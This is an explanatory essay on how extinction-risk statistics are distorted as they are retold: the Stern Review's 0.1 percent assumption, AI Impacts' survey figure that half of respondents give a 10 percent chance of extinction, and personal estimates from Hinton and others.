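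Other outlets changed the claim further. In *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, published in *Fortune* on May 4, Geier (2016) wrote that the people behind the Stern Review "believe" there is a 0.1 percent chance of extinction in any given year. He also converted 1 in 120 to 1.2 percent instead of 0.83 percent. On the technology forum Slashdot, HughPickens.com summarised Meyer's article in *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely* and attributed the 0.1 percent to the Global Challenges Foundation, as its estimate of the risk of extinction from climate change or an accidental nuclear war. Stern's team had explicitly excluded climate change from the rate.

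Nobody originally asserted the 0.1 percent figure, so it didn't begin even as a conjecture, the first of Latour and Woolgar's five types of statement. It became a claim with the word "suggested", then lost its qualifiers in the usual way.

### The critique, the errata and the correction

A Tumblr user soon posted a scathing critique, pointing out that Stern had presented 0.1 percent only as an assumption in a modelling exercise about how to count future generations, never as an empirical estimate. The Global Priorities Project responded with a page of errata. According to Sandman, the project accepted that it had borrowed a modelling assumption and should have said so clearly, and it linked to the critique. The project and the critic agreed on how the figure had changed but not on whether the distortion was inadvertent.

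The Global Priorities Project also persuaded *The Atlantic* to rewrite the article and add a note. The note said that an earlier version had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate", but it described the assumption as "the .01 chance of human extinction per year". Sandman noticed that this figure was a new mistake. A chance of .01 is 1 percent, ten times Stern's rate, and would make extinction within a century 63 percent likely.

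All of this happened within about eleven days of Meyer's article, and it's hard to see what more could have been done. Still, the correction had a limited effect. In *The end is nigh!*, Cook (2016) wrote in the bioethics newsletter BioEdge that the Oxford researchers were "eating humble pie". Yet he also wrote that "scientists" had suggested a risk of 0.1 percent a year and "perhaps as much as 0.2%", and he repeated the 9.5 percent as the chance of extinction in the next century. He gave no source for the 0.2 percent, which may come from an informal poll at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median answer for extinction by 2100 was 19 percent, or about 0.2 percent a year.

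The blogs that had copied Meyer's article kept the original wording, and *Fortune*'s article still carried the claim in April 2026, with no correction. The journalist Faye Flam wrote about the controversy for Bloomberg News, which is why Sandman was writing to her. Her editors decided on May 17 that *The Atlantic*'s article no longer interested their readers much, and they never ran Flam's piece.

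People often mistake modelling assumptions for predictions. Sandman recalls that in 2004 Marty Meltzer, an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), entered assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a program called FluAid. It returned 2 to 7.4 million deaths, which the media widely reported as the CDC's prediction for a bird flu pandemic.

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish two ways of using a probability. People use it "in context" when it directly helps them decide how to spend resources on reducing a risk, and "out of context" when it serves some other purpose, such as setting a discount rate. Rowe and Beard warn that numbers developed for use out of context are easy to misapply, because different purposes demand different levels of accuracy. Stern needed a small,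 nonzero δ. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.05 percent would have made little difference to him, but it would halve the risk in a comparison with car crashes.

### Later uses, including in debates about AI

People have continued to cite the figure as an estimate. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, discusses whether the danger of extinction, including from superintelligent AI, is a reason to give the distant future less weight. It states that the Stern Review "estimated the probability at 0.1% per year" and calculates that, at that rate, humanity would have a 99.3 percent chance of going extinct within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000.

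The post's author finds the yearly rate plausible but those survival chances much too low, and concludes that a constant rate is the wrong model. Humanity may pass through a danger such as the arrival of superintelligent AI only once, after which the risk falls. The objection is good, but it applies to a use that Stern's team never intended. They needed a simple rule for discounting, and a constant rate above zero conveniently keeps the total finite even if the sum runs forever.

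The post also reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern exaggerated the risk by a factor of at least ten, and it proposes treating both numbers as equally credible. At Ng's highest rate, 0.01 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving for 10,000 years. At Stern's 0.1 percent, the chance is one in 22,000. The average of the two chances is about 18 percent, the same as a constant rate of 0.017 percent a year would give. Over long periods the average depends mostly on the lower rate, because in nearly all the cases where humanity survives, the lower rate was the true one. The reasoning is correct, but it gives half the weight to Stern's rate, which its own authors had thought too high.

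Some recent writing avoids confusing extinction with discounting. In May 2026 the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh gave a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction*. His welfare formula has a discount rate and a separate survival term, which equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. Anyone who puts a number into the survival term therefore knows they are making a claim about extinction.

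Leigh omits a different qualifier in his lecture. He defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, then gives the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 6 as the odds of "such a catastrophe" over the coming century. Ord's number is for existential catastrophes. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) explains that this category also includes an irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias in which people survive.

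### Whether the wider argument survives

Sandman thinks the correction barely weakens the report's main point. He argues that people take precautions against car crashes even though they know a crash is unlikely, so they should be willing to do the same for unlikely catastrophes. He concedes that nobody can calculate the probability of extinction, since it has never happened, but says most people sense that the risk of some untold catastrophe isn't trivial.

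This works as a reply to people who ignore a danger merely because it is improbable, even without Stern's number. But it doesn't show how much precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one expected death. Removing a 0.1 percent risk of extinction for a year would then be worth $10,000 per person, while removing a risk of 1 in 870,000 would be worth about $11.

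The second of these estimates comes from research on natural causes of extinction led by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2016 report. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how the research used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly risk from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. The estimate excludes nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI, for which there is no comparable track record. Another researcher, Seth Baum, has cautioned that modern civilisation may be more vulnerable to natural threats than early humans were.

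The comparison with car crashes depends just as heavily on the choice of number.

| Basis | Yearly risk | Risk over a century | Multiple of an American's yearly risk from car crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's judgement, for all existential catastrophes | 0.18 percent | 17 percent | 17 |
| Stern's modelling assumption | 0.1 percent | 9.5 percent | 9.4 |
| Ng's view of Stern's rate, at most | 0.01 percent | 1 percent | 0.94 |
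| Survival of the genus *Homo*, natural causes only, at most | 0.0001 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.01 |

The break-even point is a risk of about 1 percent per century. Anyone who believes extinction is more likely than that can still accept the headline claim, but only because of that belief. Leigh cites a model by the economist Charles Jones. In some versions of it, spending 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified even if future generations count for nothing. This avoids the dispute about discounting, but the model still requires a probability of catastrophe as an input.

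Meyer's own article included a better-supported version of the comparison. He reported that only two events in the past two thousand years are known to have killed more than a tenth of the world's population. The plague of Justinian killed 13 to 17 percent in the sixth century, and the Black Death killed more than 10 percent in the fourteenth. Averaged over 2,000 years, that is a risk of at least 0.0115 percent a year for each person, slightly more than an American's yearly risk of 0.0106 percent from car crashes. Two events are a very small sample, both happened before modern medicine, and neither is evidence about nuclear weapons or AI. Most people also survived both, so they support Sandman's case for precautions against global disasters much better than they support any figure for extinction.

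## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction

The most quoted figure for extinction from AI comes from a real survey, unlike the 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, which began as an assumption. In 2023, people began to claim in talks, essays and magazine articles that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. The claim is based on one question, which 162 people answered in 2022. Critics noticed this within months, but one of them responded with a misleading number of his own, a "response rate of 4 percent".

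### The three questions

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts took everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and randomly divided them between its own survey and someone else's. It contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent. Most of the questions came from a survey the group had helped run in 2016.

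Three survey questions covered very bad outcomes. For the oldest, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Katja Grace, who led the survey, came to think that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so she added two questions in 2022. For both, respondents gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One question was about "future AI advances" causing this, and the other was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.

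*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the number of answers to each question. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025.

| Question in 2022 | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Overall outcome: "extremely bad", assuming high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5 percent |
| AI advances: extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advances | 149 | 5 percent |
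| Loss of control: extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control AI | 162 | 10 percent |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are lined up in order. The median on the loss-of-control question was 10 percent, so about half the people who answered it said 10 percent or more. Both numbers in the popular claim come from this result.

The two new results are hard to reconcile, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Grace (2022), who first reported the results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the 10 percent "weirdly more" than the 5 percent. She noted that different people had answered the two questions, and that the median was close to the divide between the two values. People prefer round numbers, so few answer 7 or 8 percent, and a handful of different answers can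 move the median straight from 5 to 10. With 162 answers, sampling error alone makes "half" uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction. AI Impacts also suggested that psychology could explain the gap, since people often find a specific story more believable than a broader category that includes it.

Grace had already made the wording less precise in a post dated August 4, 2022. The post introduced the two questions as being about human extinction, under the label "Explicit P(doom)", and mentioned "disempowerment" only in the footnotes.

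### What each retelling dropped

*No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) reports that the claim was circulating by the end of 2022. It spread widely after Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who campaigns against harmful technology, made it a main argument of "The AI Dilemma", a talk with his colleague Aza Raskin. Harris and Raskin also used it in a *New York Times* essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the physicist Max Tegmark used it in *Time*. Sundin quotes several of these versions, and the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt includes others in her Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*.

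| Version | What it dropped or changed |
|---|---|
| Harris's website | Dropped disempowerment. Turned half of the respondents into half of AI researchers. |
| Harris on Twitter | Dropped loss of control, disempowerment and "or greater", leaving "a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES". |
| Harari, Harris and Raskin in the *New York Times* | Raised the number of people who answered from 162 to over 700, and called them "top academics". |
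| Tegmark in *Time* | Dropped loss of control and disempowerment. Turned half of the respondents into half of AI researchers. |

Harris's website at least kept the condition about inability to control AI. Tegmark left it out when he wrote that half of the researchers in the field put the risk of AI wiping out humanity at 10 percent or more. His sentence therefore describes the question about AI advances, whose median was 5 percent, but uses the 10 percent figure from the question about inability to control AI.

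Tegmark could accurately have written "nearly half" if he had used the overall-outcome question, which had more than three times as many answers. On that question, 48 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" a chance of at least 10 percent. But he would have had to write "extremely bad outcomes" instead of "extinction" and mention that the question assumed high-level machine intelligence.

The "over 700" in the essay is the number of people who answered any part of the survey, which included questions unrelated to extinction, such as when AI would be able to fold laundry. "Top academics" is also a generous description. Some respondents were students, as Weiss-Blatt points out, and others worked in industry.

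A later version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The page, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, cites "a 2022 survey of 738 attendees" of NeurIPS and ICML, 48 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. This is more careful than the versions from 2023, because it uses the question with the most answers and quotes its wording. But 559 people answered that question, not 738, and the page omits the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. It also calls the respondents attendees, although AI Impacts contacted people who had published papers at the conferences, whether or not they attended. This makes the respondents sound less expert than they were, since anyone can buy a ticket without having a paper accepted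 by reviewers. Weiss-Blatt made the same mistake while arguing the opposite case.

### The "4 percent response rate"

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the claim in her newsletter in spring 2023. Techdirt quotes her as finding that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Eighty-one is exactly half of 162, so she may have calculated the number rather than counted it. If the median was exactly 10 percent, the number was probably at least 82, but one more person doesn't affect the argument.

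Weiss-Blatt called it a stretch to generalize from 81 people to half of all AI researchers, of whom there are hundreds of thousands. The small number is not a serious problem in itself, because pollsters routinely estimate the opinions of millions of people from a thousand answers, and 162 answers from a random sample would put the true share between 42 and 58 percent. It matters more which researchers AI Impacts contacted and which of them replied.

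Sundin, writing for the optimistic news site Warp News, tried to address the second question by dividing the 162 answers by the 4,271 people AI Impacts had contacted, which gave a response rate of 4 percent. The figure appears in the article's subtitle, its summary and a section heading. According to Upcarta (2023), a site that collects reading recommendations, the article came out on May 9, 2023, and the next day the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge called it worth reading.

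The division is correct, but the result is not a response rate, because AI Impacts showed the loss-of-control question only to a random subset of respondents and the rest had no chance to answer it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in response to such criticisms, Grace explains that random assignment kept the survey short while allowing it to cover more questions. Sundin also calculated that 22 percent of the 738 respondents had answered the question, and called that low too. Weiss-Blatt gave the same percentage but correctly wrote that only a small share of people "were asked".

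The FAQ mostly describes the 2023 survey, but the 2022 results page supports the same reply. It states that participants received random subsets of the questions, and that the two extinction questions went to different groups of participants. People who had taken an earlier survey were a partial exception, because AI Impacts gave them their old questions again, but neither extinction question had been in the 2016 survey. The page did not say how many people had answered either question. Readers had to find that in the dataset, where a count of 162 beside a total of 738 can easily look as if most participants refused to answer.

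The FAQ also replies that few people dropped out. That is true of 2023, when 95 percent of respondents finished, but the claim is much weaker for 2022, when only 536 of 738 (73 percent) did. The extinction questions come near the end of AI Impacts' questionnaire, just before the questions about the respondents themselves, so many people probably left before reaching them.

A fairer response rate for the loss-of-control question takes both facts into account. The 162 people who answered it were about 30 percent of the 536 who finished. If AI Impacts would have shown it to the same share of everyone it contacted, that is about 1,290 people, of whom 162 answered:

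162 / (0.30 × 4,271) ≈ 0.125

This gives a response rate of about 12.5 percent, assuming hardly anyone who saw the question skipped it. That is three times Sundin's figure but lower than the 17 percent for the whole survey.

If everyone who dropped out had answered below 10 percent, the share answering 10 percent or more would have fallen from 50 to 36 percent. If they had all answered 10 percent or more, it would have risen to 64 percent. Neither extreme is likely. Of the 202 people who didn't finish, 179 had not answered the overall-outcome question, which came less than halfway through, so most seem to have left well before the two extinction questions. Some may have left because the overall-outcome question also mentions extinction, but the counts aren't enough to tell.

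Sundin's other objections are stronger. He pointed out that Harris, Tegmark and Harari had used the question with the higher median and ignored the one with the lower. He also noted that more than twice as many people gave at least a 50 percent chance to an "extremely good" outcome (110 of 559) as to an "extremely bad" one (50). He wrote that, by the standards of the popular claim, one might as well announce that AI will lead to paradise.

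Sundin also criticised a comparison that often accompanied the claim, between developing AI and boarding a plane when half of its engineers see a 10 percent risk of a crash. Engineers can inspect a plane and have records of earlier crashes, but nobody knew how to build the AI in question. He thought asking AI researchers about its risks was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets.

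### A larger survey in 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, drawing respondents from six publication venues instead of two. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means, and Grace and colleagues add the shares of respondents who answered 10 percent or more. One new question was about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within the next 100 years.

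| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall outcome "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5 percent | 9 percent | 38 percent |
| AI advances | 1,321 | 5 percent | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5 percent | 14 percent | 41 percent |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10 percent | 19 percent | 51 percent |

The table shows that a small difference in answers can double the median. The share of people who answered 10 percent or above was only four points higher for loss of control than for AI advances, but that put it over half, so the median was 10 percent instead of 5. A gap of four points between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Still, loss of control also had the higher median in 2022, so the wording may have some real effect.

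The share on the overall-outcome question fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses the 2022 figure, though the 2023 results had been public for well over a year when the book came out. The 2022 survey also had only about a fifth as many answers to that question.

The press mostly reported the 5 percent. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that "leading AI scientists" saw a 5 percent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This repeats Tegmark's mistake in reverse, because the question about uncontrollable AI was the one with a median of 10 percent. It also presents the median answer as a joint finding. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), Grace had warned against a different misreading, that 5 percent of researchers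 expect disaster. The median hides wide disagreement. In 2022, a quarter of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 9 percent put it at 50 percent or more.

### Who answered

Because 85 percent of the people contacted didn't respond, the results could be badly off if worried researchers were more willing to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", offering $50 and sending several reminders. About 15 percent of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and the first two pages they saw didn't mention extinction.

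Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Women were 66 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people who worked in industry were 61 percent as common. People in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median probability of extinction, 10 percent compared with 5. Their underrepresentation may have led the survey to understate concern about extinction.

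The artificial intelligence researcher Margaret Mitchell (no relation to the newsletter's author) suspected a different bias. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that such surveys attract junior people who don't have much email to answer. She was right that seniority affected who replied, since researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely as average to take part. But 59 percent of those who did gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, about the same as the 58 percent for all respondents. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, the figure was 48 percent. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't address her other objection, that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

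The best evidence against the idea that worried respondents skewed the results comes from a subgroup AI Impacts looked at separately, those who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm.

This is a much better defense of the 5 percent median than of the claim that half of researchers see a 10 percent chance. A median of 5 percent means that fewer than half of this group said 10 percent or more. Among those who had thought a lot about the issue, the median was 9 percent. The popular claim is therefore more sensitive to who takes part. How much more is unclear, because one of the paper's tables looks wrong. In that table, 71 percent of people who had thought a lot about the issue put the chance of an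 extremely bad outcome above 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. Those two groups would then include about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 respondents who said 10 percent or more, so almost none of the 900 or so people in between could have given that answer.

Critics have also questioned who ran and funded the survey. Weiss-Blatt noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute handled AI Impacts' finances, and that much of its money came from funders worried about AI risk. Grace replied that funding was easy to find and that the group had spent about $100,000 on payments meant to reduce bias. The funders are a good reason to examine the survey's method, but they don't show that it is flawed. Weiss-Blatt's complaint that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 survey has been out of date since October 2025.

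### Whether the answers mean much

Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take it. He told Scientific American that many of its questions were asked from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume the existence of machines that might never be built. The question about overall outcomes does require that assumption, but the extinction questions don't, so anyone who thinks such machines are impossible can answer zero to those. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

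Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and other answers in the survey support him. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, while another estimated when they could do every occupation that well. The two events should be close together, but the forecasts for a 50 percent chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Answers also varied with how the question was asked. People who stated how many years it would take to reach a given probability of such machines gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of those who stated the probability for a given number of years implied 34 years.

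Small probabilities may be even more sensitive to wording. In a separate study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some of them first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million.

AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its results. It argues that someone who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1 percent, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if they all meant something tiny. These are reasonable replies to the idea that people mistyped small numbers. They are weaker against the possibility that respondents had no definite number in mind before being asked, in which case the form of the question would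 partly determine their answers.

Grace concedes that the questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. This separate weakness affects every popular version of the claim. She thinks the share for extinction may be low, since some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. She calls the forecasts rough guesses but defends collecting them. People had often said that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and she argues that even rough guesses from thousands of researchers are enough to refute that.

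### Other surveys

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and promised in the FAQ to publish the results "soon". As of May 2026, the FAQ was still the newest post on AI Impacts' blog. It includes one small result from 2024. AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link to explain why, and 12 used it. Two of them said that one of their motives was to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

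A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent thought the two were about equal and 9 percent saw more risks. The survey had a response rate of 4 percent, according to AI Impacts.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". When researchers described their concerns in their own words, 9.9 percent of the answers were about misuse, 8.8 percent about misinformation and 7.1 percent about jobs.

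These results are mostly compatible with AI Impacts', though they appear to conflict. Respondents to the 2023 survey were optimistic too, with 68 percent finding good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Someone who puts extinction at 5 percent may also think first of misinformation when asked about AI's dangers, because misinformation is already here. AI Impacts named the danger for its respondents, whereas an open question measures which dangers people think of themselves.

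More direct contrary evidence comes from a 2019 survey in which Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 authors from the same two conferences a version of the overall-outcome question. The median probability they gave for "extremely bad" was 2 percent, compared with 5 percent in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In a separate 2022 survey, 36 percent of language-processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The researchers were asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible, so their answers can't be converted into a probability.

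### The wording that the data support

The wording on Harris's website came closest to what the 2022 survey found. With two changes, it would be accurate: about half of the machine learning researchers who answered one survey question saw at least a 10 percent chance that human inability to control AI will cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 2023 survey, which had four times as many answers, also supports this statement.

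"Half" is too high for the three questions that don't include the condition about control. In 2023, between 38 and 47 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent on those questions, so "about four in ten" would be a fair summary. No version of the question supports a number for extinction alone.

The best-supported claim is that most respondents in 2023 gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. This held for all four wordings of the question, and the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject.

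## Personal probabilities of AI catastrophe

AI Impacts collected anonymous answers, but many of the percentages in public arguments about AI come from named people, especially Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Researchers call such a number a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term seems to have started on LessWrong in 2009 and became widely known in 2023, but there is no agreed definition of doom.

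A personal probability measures how strongly one person believes something will happen. You can interpret it as a betting price. If you think there is a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow, you should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The rules of probability require your numbers to be consistent with each other, but they don't give you a starting number, so two people can follow the rules, look at the same evidence, and say 1 percent and 60 percent.

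Someone can sincerely believe there is a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe without having calculated anything. The source of the figure is then that person's judgement, and the figure is reasonably well documented if somebody recorded the event it refers to, the period it covers and the person's reasons.

Checking whether the judgement was any good is much harder. A weather forecaster who often says "30 percent" can count how many of those days were wet, but extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. Survival would provide only weak evidence. If humanity gets through the period in question, the odds favouring someone who said 1 percent over someone who said 10 percent increase by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

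### One list, several questions

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* pointed out that influential people had been saying similar things for years. It listed Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction, Elon Musk's "as high as 20%", and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

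These four estimates may not describe the same event, since Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that most people survive. They also cover different periods. News reports usually attach 30 years to Hinton's figure. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent per decade would compound to 27 percent over 30 years, which is above the top of Hinton's range. The risk probably isn't constant, so this conversion is rough, but it shows that the two men may disagree more than they appear to when their numbers are compared directly.

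The table combines two entries from Axios with some from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The website's list is longer and includes more of the original wording.

| Person | Figure | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10 percent | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
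| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20 percent | Most humans die | Within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46 percent | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | The same |
| Victoria Krakovna, 2023 | 20 percent | Krakovna herself dies from AI | Before 2100 |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI, if it is "badly done" |

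A list could give either 20 or 46 percent for Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. In May 2023 *The Independent* reported a third figure from him, a 50 percent chance of "doom".

The choice of event can change a number even more. In an online discussion in 2026, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. He also said he mostly agreed with an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives an extinction risk of about 9 percent.

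### Hinton's 10 to 20 percent

Hinton at first declined to give a number. In March 2023, a CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed and said the chance was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was "not inconceivable" and that he would say no more. News articles repeated "not inconceivable", often without the rest, which prompted a LessWrong user to post the transcript as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

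In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, Geoffrey Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50 percent. He said he didn't usually give that figure "because there are other people who think it's less", and that a plausible figure taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know" was 10 to 20 percent.

So by his own account, he lowered the figure because of other people's views. He didn't say whose views he included or how he weighted them, and he was wrong about at least one person's view. Earlier in the session he had put Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster at 99.999 percent, but the website for Yudkowsky's book denies this and says such confidence would be "insane".

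Later reports mostly leave out this explanation and present the range as a change in Hinton's forecast. In December 2024, Hinton was asked on a BBC radio programme whether he had changed his mind about a one in ten chance of catastrophe. He replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." The guest editor, former British chancellor Sajid Javid, told him he was going up, and Hinton answered, "If anything." A *Guardian* report of the exchange, copied by the blog *AI vs hoomans🍌* (2024), described the event as human extinction within three decades. A newsletter in January 2026 described the same range as a fall from 50 percent. But Hinton had already given 10 to 20 percent six months before the radio interview, alongside his higher personal figure.

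The event to which the figure was attached also changed. In 2025 TechSpot quoted Hinton as agreeing with Musk that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems "will take over", which does not necessarily mean that everyone dies. That October, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) again described the event as extinction within three decades. By September 2026 it had become "societal collapse" in *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios article about a podcast on which Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the figure.

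Hinton has repeatedly said that his estimate has a weak basis. The sentence that TechSpot quoted ends with "but that's just a wild guess", and he used the phrase "wild guess" again on CNN in August 2026. In September he told the BBC that 10 percent "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted those words but left out his next remark, that nobody really knows how to arrive at a reasonable estimate. A Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), includes both. It attributes the "over 10 percent" figure to Coxon, while Axios attributes it to Hubinger.

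The podcast Keen On America describes Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate as his way of saying he has no more idea than anyone else. That slightly overstates his uncertainty, since he also told the BBC that it would be silly to put the risk at only 1 percent. He seems confident that the danger is substantial but has no method for quantifying it.

He also told the BBC that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. His public percentage has hardly changed over that time. This could be because the timing never affected his view of the risk, or because the percentage isn't based on much.

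### Why a compromise figure counts some opinions twice

Forecasters distinguish between an independent impression, which is what you would think if you ignored other people's conclusions, and an all-things-considered view, which takes them into account. Hinton's "more than 50 percent" is his independent impression, and 10 to 20 percent is his all-things-considered view. Adjusting towards well-informed people who disagree is often sensible, and the lower figure might be the better one for Hinton to use if he were making a decision alone.

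If someone lists the adjusted figure alongside the opinions that went into it, the list's average counts those opinions twice. Suppose three researchers have independent impressions of 50, 5 and 5 percent, which average 20. The first researcher hears the others' views and publishes 20 percent as a compromise. The list is now 20, 5 and 5, which averages 10. The two lower opinions together have eight-ninths of the weight instead of two-thirds, because they count in their own entries and again in the first researcher's.

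If all three researchers compromise, the list becomes 20, 20 and 20. The average is right again, but the list no longer shows that they disagreed, and readers may mistake the matching numbers for independent confirmation.

The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes only the first half of Hinton's remark, which puts the risk at more than 50 percent, and labels it as his personal estimate. That is the correct half to use in a list of separate opinions, but readers can't learn from it that Hinton gives a much lower figure when he takes other people's opinions into account. Newspapers generally quote only the lower figure and omit his personal estimate.

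News coverage can also make two experts seem to confirm each other, even when neither has adjusted their estimate toward the other's. Axios cited Hinton's older estimate to show that Hubinger's view was nothing new, and Semafor reported that Hinton was "echoing" a comment from one of Anthropic's leading scientists.

### Prompted answers

Some of the figures in these lists began as replies to somebody else's number or wording. In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed experts to ask, among other questions about AI, for the probability of "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI". He defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as humans suffering. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that it depended on the definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually, but saw a big difference between extinction within a year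 of human-level AI and within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

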